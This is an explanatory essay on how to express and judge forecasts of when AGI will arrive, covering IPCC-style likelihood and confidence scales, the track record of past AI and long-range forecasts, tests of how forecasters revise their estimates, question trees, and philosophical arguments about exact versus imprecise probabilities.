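| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Under the guidance, readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities.

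Sea-level rise shows why the IPCC reports both likelihood and confidence. Physicists understand well how water expands as it warms, but not how fast the Antarctic ice sheet could break up. Much of the ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, where a retreat may sustain itself once it starts, and very tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under very high emissions, compared with the 1995–2014 average, with medium confidence. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters, with low confidence, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. Its chart shows this higher rise as a separate dashed line outside the likely range.

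The panel had tried other approaches. In 2007 its highest projection of sea level rise was 0.59 meters, but the panel noted in its report that the ranges excluded rapid changes in ice flow. A city that planned for 0.59 meters would have ignored the process most likely to push the sea higher. In 2013 the panel had medium confidence that a partial collapse in Antarctica would add no more than several tenths of a meter this century. By 2021 it was less sure, although scientists had learned a lot since 2013. Showing the poorly understood case separately lets an engineer use the likely range for a road that is easy to raise and check the dashed line before siting a power station.

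Likelihood and confidence can also change separately in AI forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed but that they had become somewhat more confident because their models and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, they estimated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. This suggests that the extra confidence was premature, though METR's estimate is too rough to prove the model wrong.

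Forecasters won't necessarily become more certain as time passes. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that a year of new data should reduce the uncertainty on average. But if AGI came to look further off, the uncertainty could grow, because the probability would spread over more years.

### An AGI forecast on two scales

In the IPCC's language, the LEAP figures might read like this:

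> It is unlikely (20%) that most LEAP panelists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. It is about as likely as not that they will agree by 2050 (40%) or by 2065 (60%), and likely that they will before 2100 (80%). Confidence is low because the evidence is indirect and experts disagree by decades. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks could arrive before 2028 (low confidence).

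The numbers have to stay because the same phrase covers both 40% and 60%. The last sentence serves the same purpose as the dashed line, but readers could easily take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", even though Lifland and colleagues gave AI of that kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

In the sea-level example, the IPCC left the poorly understood ice processes out of its likely range, whereas LEAP's panelists could give fast AI research as much weight as they liked. Anyone who moved the panel's dates earlier to allow for fast AI research might be counting it twice. Forecasters therefore need to state whether their main figures include the special case.

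### A short template

The example below is invented and describes a forecast made at the start of 2027.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | AI can do any job that people do remotely from a computer, for no more than they cost to employ. It counts when a system exists, even if few employers use it. |
| Unconditional quantiles | 10% by 2031, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2041, 75% by 2051, 90% by 2066. These allow for slowdowns, wars and regulation. |
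| Chance of never | 6% |
| Models used | METR's time-horizon trend (60% of the weight) and the number of years without success since 1956 (40%) |
| Confidence | Low. The two models' medians are decades apart, and nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. |

Few people outside the field will read a table like this. One commenter on Ord's essay suggests giving them just the 25%, 50% and 75% points, as American colleges do with admitted students' test scores. Ord suggests telling a general audience, in a single sentence, that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

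## What past forecasts show about accuracy

Nobody can check a forecast that AGI will probably arrive before 2040 until AGI arrives or 2040 comes. Until then, people deciding how much to trust such forecasts can look at how older forecasts turned out and how well today's forecasters have predicted nearer milestones.

### Old dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, although some predictions were about superintelligence and others about something slightly below human level. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed had clustered at about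 the same distance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both accept the finding. They had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a date as recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. So the groups do differ, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. The corrected data still show the long-standing tendency to place AI about twenty years away, though they are sparse.

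In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that he looked for a broader record, covering forecasts of any kind made at least ten years ahead, and could learn little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, someone predicted in 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Other forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1980 of 6.35 billion people in 2000, but few forecasters said how confident they were. Without that, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated, having claimed 50% confidence, or badly overconfident, having claimed 90%. Most exercises also lacked a simple method to compare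 against, so he couldn't separate skilled forecasts from easy ones.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

The best long-range test avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked political forecasters for the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers once the 25 years were up.

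They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The last column gives the approximate score for someone who answered every question with the true overall frequency of change.

| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for every question |
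|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists and non-specialists both beat a baseline that nobody could have known in advance. Specialists were clearly better at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

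This is evidence that some people can forecast some events decades ahead, but the study was small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics, the team suspects that the high scores reflect both easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

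Unclear events had little effect on the scores. India had tested a bomb in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, but treating it as one from 1988 left the five-year scores unchanged because nearly all the other cases were clear. An AGI forecast concerns a single event, so one disputed ruling on whether it had happened could reverse the whole score.

### Who underestimated recent AI progress

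More forecasts can be scored for nearer milestones. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, so he was also scoring himself, and the first row is his own forecast. The LEAP experts' forecasts come from two posts by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organizes the panel: *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and an account of its spring 2026 survey.

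| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
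| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The METR forecast became outdated fastest. Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and that METR published the new figure before the survey closed. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

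In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecast for company revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high.

But who counts as "almost everyone" depends on who was asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely.

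| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
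| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was about right on benchmarks overall, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts in an older tournament were further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

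| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the actual amount removed, and the specialists' was 60 times. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts did somewhat better than the first rule but not the second.

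### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, thirty years away, according to Todd. OpenAI's AI solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

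Other groups' forecasts were more accurate, but still far off. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea.

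A forecaster whose median is thirty years away, and who expects a constant hazard rate, gives the event a chance of 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5%, of happening within two years. If it does happen that soon, the outcome counts heavily against the forecast but doesn't prove that it was unreasonable at the time, since a good forecaster who makes a hundred such forecasts should expect a few to miss this way.

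Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people can predict "grind", or progress from steady work, much better than insight. Their examples of insight were famous unsolved problems in mathematics and computing, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when such problems will be solved.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A journal can take years to publish a major proof, so the question's wording could keep it open long after AI has done what most people thought it meant.

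### How much the misses count for

Many of these misses have the same cause, so they should not be counted as independent errors. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such forecasts will all be too slow if the new trend holds and all too fast if it doesn't. If five benchmarks were independent, the chance that all five would beat the forecaster's medians would be 1 in 32. If the same trend drives all five, the chance is 1 in 2, and five misses provide little more evidence about the forecaster's accuracy than one would. The size of a miss still matters, because a benchmark score that already exceeds the 2030 forecast in 2025 is harder to excuse than five scores that come in slightly early.

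Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that doesn't show when the economy will change. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on output or employment by 2026, and he thinks that prediction has held up. But he also thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. People who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late made the same prediction about the economy, so its success doesn't favor either group. Most forecasts of economic effects can't be checked yet. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the next five years.

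Even the forecasters who were right about benchmarks underestimated AI revenue by half. Revenue is also an economic measure, but it reflects what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

A good short-term record is weak evidence of good long-term judgment. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of the risks by 2100. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. A forecaster may expect HLMI later because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks have little to do with replacing workers. Benchmark results can test only the first view. People in that survey may also later disagree about what they were forecasting, because descriptions of HLMI differ. Epoch AI describes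 it as covering every task, seemingly including robotics, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering every cognitive task.

Short-term questions can reward forecasters for always predicting no change, which, as Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, does well until it fails. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, someone who says 2% gets a worse Brier score than someone who says 0% in every year without a disaster, and may take decades to overtake them. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study benefited in the same way on another question. In 1997 they gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance, while the others gave it 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, and would have scored worse if there had been one.

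### Judging forecasters by their revisions

There is a check that doesn't require waiting for AGI. Suppose someone gives "AGI by 2040" a 40% chance and thinks next year's news is equally likely to move that to 55% or to 25%. The average of the two is 40%. If the forecaster expected to be at 50% next year, they should say 50% now, because they already believe whatever makes them expect it. In symbols,

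P(event) = sum of P(news) × P(event, given that news),

so a coherent forecaster's expected revision is zero. Someone who keeps moving in the same direction may be reacting too slowly to the evidence.

For one forecaster, though, a run of revisions in the same direction is weak evidence. If each revision is as likely to go up as down, four in a row will all go the same way one time in eight. The odds can also be uneven. A forecaster at 50% might see a 90% chance of rising to 53% and a 10% chance of falling to 23%, which averages 50%. With the same odds each time, four rises in a row would happen about two-thirds of the time. A person who thinks AI will probably keep improving but might stall should expect many small moves toward earlier dates and perhaps one big move toward later ones.

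The passage of time has the opposite effect, since each year without the event lowers the chance that it will happen by a given date. The expected revision is still zero, because the possible jump to 100% if the event happens offsets this fall. But on most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, so without other news, people revising their forecasts today should move their dates later. That makes a long run of moves toward earlier dates somewhat more suspicious.

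The researcher survey's HLMI date moved earlier in every round. Portfolio notes that the wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from researchers giving earlier dates. Most of that shift happened between 2022 and 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that the date moved 13 years earlier. Each round also drew a new sample of researchers, so the changes don't show how any one person's forecast changed. The pattern is consistent with researchers being slow to recognize their field's progress, but also with a single large surprise.

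LEAP can track how individual participants' answers change. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than a point and 11% going down by more than a point. A single shift like this is no reason to suspect a fault in the forecasting.

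Metaculus's medians pass the test over the past year. The date for "weakly general" AI moved later and then back again. The date for "general" AI moved earlier twice, to November 2030 in the latest figures, but this means little because two moves are as likely to be in the same direction as in opposite directions. The medians can also move because Metaculus members join or leave, even when nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Moving in both directions is a good sign, though a forecaster could do so for years and still be wrong.

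### Choosing informative early questions

Some of the questions that will resolve soon are poor tests of forecasters' accuracy. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A "yes" would favor the specialists nine to one, but a "no", which both groups expect, would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The answer also depends on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

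McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find better forecasting questions. The method starts from a distant "ultimate question", here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and works back to events that would change people's answers.

1. Interviewers ask each expert for a probability on the ultimate question.
2. The expert names earlier events that are at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Some of these branch from others, which gives a tree.
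3. Researchers turn the events into questions with clear answers.
4. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and what they would think about the ultimate question if it happened and if it didn't.
5. Researchers rank the questions by how much the forecasters expect to learn from them.

The expected revision is zero for every question, so the ranking has to use the expected size of the revision. The invented example below uses a simple version of this measure, with a forecaster who gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job by 2035.

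| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance | New probability if yes | New probability if no | Expected size of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes most month-long office projects unaided | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
| AI solves another famous mathematics problem | 90% | 41% | 31% | 1.8 points |
| A large company runs with no human staff | 1% | 99% | 39.4% | 1.2 points |

The last event would be the most dramatic, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster expects to learn almost nothing by asking about it. The mathematics question is also nearly useless, because the forecaster already expects a "yes".

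McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. They compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, provided only about 6% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

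Eight raters is very few, and they were estimating how they would react to events that hadn't happened. People may change their minds by more or less than they expect, and McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this as questions resolve in 2030. The interviews also took a lot of work. The questions were designed to be informative about extinction, so someone who wants to know when AI will replace office workers would need a new tree, with a definition of "replace" at the top.

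## Whether to give a single probability at all

Forecasters give exact numbers in every method so far, including the interviews behind McCaslin and colleagues' question trees. But AGI forecasts differ so widely that a reader may doubt whether "40% by 2035" is better founded than 30% or 50%. Some philosophers think a rational person always has an exact probability. Others think a range is sometimes more honest, and a few reject giving any probability to events that depend on future discoveries.

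### The betting argument

Suppose a forecaster must set prices for two tickets, one that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and one that pays $100 if it doesn't, and a bookmaker can choose to buy or sell either ticket at its price. If the prices are $40 and $50, the bookmaker buys both tickets for $90 and collects $100 whatever happens. If they are $40 and $70, the bookmaker sells both for $110 and pays out $100. The forecaster is safe from a sure loss only if the prices add up to $100. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that prices must obey the laws of probability to avoid every sure loss of this kind.

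*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) points out that this argument requires people to take one side of every bet. The statistician Peter Walley dropped that requirement. His forecaster might buy the AGI ticket for up to $10, sell it for $60 or more, and refuse to trade in between. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against those prices, so a forecaster can avoid sure losses without giving a single probability. Still, many real decisions are more like de Finetti's bets. A government deciding whether to retrain workers has to take a side, because doing nothing means not retraining them.

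Critics often complain that an exact probability hides how much evidence supports it. Someone might assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to a coin nobody has tossed. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how much new evidence changes each probability. Under Laplace's rule, three heads in a row raise the chance of another from 50% to 80% for the untested coin, but only to 51% for the tested one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), this answers part of the complaint but can't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

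### A range from 10% to 60%

Walley represents a forecaster's belief with an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI progress. The slow model gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2050, and the fast model gives 60% and 85%. Someone who thought the models equally likely would say 35% by 2035. This forecaster sees no basis for any particular weighting, so their set contains every possible mixture of the two distributions.

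The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. "AGI by 2035" therefore gets 10% to 60%, and "no AGI by 2035" gets 40% to 90%. Giving a range of probabilities is different from being unsure of the date. Toby Ord's distribution over dates is very wide, but it still gives one exact probability for each year.

The set also contains information that the ranges leave out. The slow model gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2035 and 2050, and the fast model gives 25%, so every mixture of the two gives between 20% and 25%. The ranges alone, 10% to 60% by 2035 and 30% to 85% by 2050, would allow anything from 0% to 75%.

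Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the case for ranges with an urn of a hundred marbles of unknown colors. If "black" and "not black" seem equally likely, the chance of drawing a black marble is 1/2. If the eleven basic colors named in English seem equally likely, it is 1/11. The philosopher James Joyce concludes that anyone who gives an exact answer is claiming evidence that nobody has. Choosing a reference class for AGI involves a similar problem.

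A range can also come from a vague definition. The forecaster who gave a 60% chance to remote-work AI by 2035, and a 20% chance to machines that can do every task, could have reported "20% to 60% for AGI". More evidence about AI may not narrow that range, but choosing a definition would reduce it to one number. Forecasters who report a range therefore need to explain where it comes from.

### Choosing a plan with a range

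Suppose a foundation adopts the range of 10% to 60% and has to decide what to fund. The values below are invented and measure how much good each plan does.

| Plan | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Expected value at 10% | At 35% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short projects | 100 | 20 | 28 | 48 | 68 |
| A long research program | 10 | 60 | 55 | 42.5 | 30 |
| Half the money on each | 55 | 40 | 41.5 | 45.25 | 49 |

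Under maximin expected utility, the foundation compares each plan's lowest expected value across the set. The lowest value is 28 for short projects and 30 for the research program, so it chooses the program over short projects. A more permissive rule accepts any plan that does best under at least one distribution in the set. This is a simple version of a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Short projects do best when the chance of AGI by 2035 is above about 31%, and the program does best below that. The set includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold, so the foundation may choose either plan. Someone with an exact probability of 35% would have to choose short projects.

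Splitting the money has a minimum expected value of 41.5, so maximin ranks it above both other plans. With an exact probability, the split's expected value is the average of the other two and can't beat the better one. A foundation that had one would need another reason to split, such as each plan doing less good per dollar as it gets bigger.

Many people in experiments make choices that fit maximin but don't fit any exact probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer betting on red to betting on blue, which makes sense if red is more likely. But they also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue", which makes sense only if red is less likely. Maximin explains both choices, because the chance of red is 1/3 while the chance of blue could be as low as zero, and the chance of "not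 red" is 2/3 while the chance of "not blue" could be as low as 1/3.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that there is no good rule for acting on a range of probabilities, so rational people must have exact ones. He imagines a person who gives rain a 10% to 80% chance and cares only about money. Someone tells this person about two bets in advance, then offers them one right after the other.

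| | Rain | No rain | Average gain at 10% | Average gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. A person with an exact probability will always accept at least one, because Bet A is worth taking below 60% and Bet B above 40%. But under the permissive rule, a person with the range may refuse Bet A because it loses money on average at 80%, and then refuse Bet B because it loses money on average at 10%.

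Elga considers several repairs. One is to act on the midpoint of a person's range, here 45%. But evidence too weak to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too weak to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Another is to require anyone who has refused Bet A to take Bet B. Elga objects that the money at stake in Bet B is the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

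In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) later accepted that maximin escapes the argument. A person who follows maximin and thinks ahead will see that refusing Bet A would lead them to refuse Bet B too and gain nothing, while taking Bet A would lead them to take Bet B and gain $5. But Elga adds that maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Other philosophers reject more of Elga's argument. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that Elga's argument fails if having an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness. The bets are a good reason to judge a series of decisions together, but a person can do that and still have a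 range.

### When evidence widens a range

Learning something can turn an exact probability into a range, which philosophers call dilation. In a version of Roger White's standard example adapted to AGI, a clairvoyant takes a fair coin and writes "AGI by 2035" on one side and "no AGI by 2035" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The clairvoyant then paints over the markings that show which side is heads and tosses the coin.

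Before looking at the coin, the forecaster with the 10% to 60% range gives heads a 50% chance. If "AGI by 2035" lands face up, the coin has landed heads if and only if AGI will arrive by 2035, so the chance of heads becomes 10% to 60%. If the other statement lands face up, it becomes 40% to 90%. White objects that if people know their probability will become a wide range whatever they see, they should already have a wide range.

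One reply is to look at each distribution in the set separately. A distribution that gives AGI a 10% chance changes the probability of heads to 10% after one result and to 90% after the other. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 50%, which satisfies the rule that a forecaster's expected revision is zero. A group of people with different exact probabilities for AGI would also start out agreeing about heads and end up disagreeing, without any of them making a mistake. Eva and Stern find in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to probability ranges.

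But dilation still creates a practical problem for maximin. Suppose the forecaster owns a ticket that pays $100 on heads and has a standing offer of $45 for it. Before looking at the coin, the forecaster values the ticket at $50 and keeps it. After looking, the ticket's lowest expected value is either $10 or $40, so the forecaster sells. Knowing this in advance, the forecaster would pay almost $5 not to look. A foundation that followed maximin could have a similar reason to avoid a study of AI progress.

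### When evidence doesn't narrow a range

The opposite problem is belief inertia, in which a range stays just as wide however much evidence arrives. A range of 10% to 60% for AGI arriving by 2035 would narrow to between 92% and 99% after evidence that is 100 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. But a range of 0% to 100% would not narrow, because updating never moves a probability of 0% or 100%, and the probabilities in between would still cover the rest of the range.

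Leaving out the extreme probabilities doesn't always help, because the set can also contain stubborn distributions that hardly react to evidence. Bradley explains this with a coin that may be biased. After h heads in n tosses, each distribution in the set gives the next toss a chance of heads equal to

(γλ + h) / (λ + n),

where γ is the chance it gave heads at the start and λ is how stubborn it is. Starting with λ = 10 is like having already seen ten imaginary tosses. If the set has no upper limit on λ, some distributions in it will always have barely moved.

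Bradley solves this by setting a maximum, λmax. After h heads in n tosses, the range then runs from h / (n + λmax) to (h + λmax) / (n + λmax). With a maximum of 10, the range starts at 0–100%, narrows to 64–73% after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and reaches 69–70% after 700 in 1,000. Bradley thinks the choice of maximum can reasonably depend on how willing a person is to risk being wrong.

The maximum matters much more for AGI because there is little evidence. If each of the 70 years without AGI counts as a toss that landed tails, a maximum of 10 gives AGI a 0% to 12.5% chance next year, while a maximum of 300 gives it 0% to 81%. The evidence doesn't determine which maximum to use. Vallinder argues that people who avoid inertia have to make a largely subjective choice about what to include in the set, which is what many of them disliked about exact probabilities.

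### The unpredictability of knowledge

Some people think that even giving a range claims too much. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally, as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains, that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge affects it and nobody can predict by rational methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.

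According to the forum post *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, the physicist David Deutsch considers the concept of probability invalid for outcomes that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Noah's notes, a personal website that quotes Deutsch, gives the example that people in 1900 didn't consider nuclear power and the internet unlikely, because they had never thought of them. On Deutsch's view, if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had, a forecaster who says "40% by 2035" is making a prophecy.

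The argument is strong against predicting the content of a discovery, but predicting its timing doesn't require knowing that content. In 1990, for example, a mathematician could have bet on whether anyone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem by 2000 without knowing how the proof would work. Davidson likewise used only the dates of past discoveries to estimate that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance each year of settling a notable open conjecture. Forecasters also already have an idea of AGI, though a vague one, unlike people who had never imagined the internet.

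Deutsch could reply that new knowledge can change the rate. That happened in mathematics in 2026, when AI solved hundreds of open problems, and a forecast for that year based on the old rate would have been far off. People close to a discovery may not see it coming either. Andrew Wiles was about to give up on Fermat's Last Theorem on the morning in September 1994 when he found the idea that completed his proof.

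These examples show that such probabilities can be badly wrong, but not that they are meaningless. A person can have a credence without a good theory of how the event will come about. Forecasters have also sometimes been accurate about unfinished research. For example, the median forecast of Epoch AI's participants came within a point of the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. Deutsch's argument is stronger if AGI depends on a new idea than if it mostly requires more computing power and better versions of known methods. Rejecting all probabilities here would also rule out the claim that AGI is too unlikely to prepare for.

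### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners can prepare for AGI without first agreeing on a probability. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who also defined deep uncertainty, developed a method called robust decision making. It works roughly like this:

1. Analysts list several plans and the facts that people can't agree on.
2. A computer simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assigning them probabilities.
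3. The analysts look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. They change the plan to handle those conditions and test it again.

Suppose a government tests a retraining program in 1,000 simulated futures and it fails in 180. This doesn't mean the program has an 18% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. But if nearly all the failures occur when AI replaces office workers before 2032 and within three years of first being able to do their jobs, the government knows what to protect against. It might arrange emergency unemployment payments that can start quickly, then run the simulations again.

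In a 2026 report for RAND, a policy research organization, Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios. They think governments should prepare for early AGI as defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They favor spending that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. But they warn against justifying unlimited spending by arguing that being unprepared would be worse. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems, and premature rules can favor large companies over small ones.

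One proposal is for governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself. Under this proposal, such an event should not set off an automatic response, since AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable without any single one changing policy much. It is also hard to know beforehand what a milestone will mean or what the right response will be.

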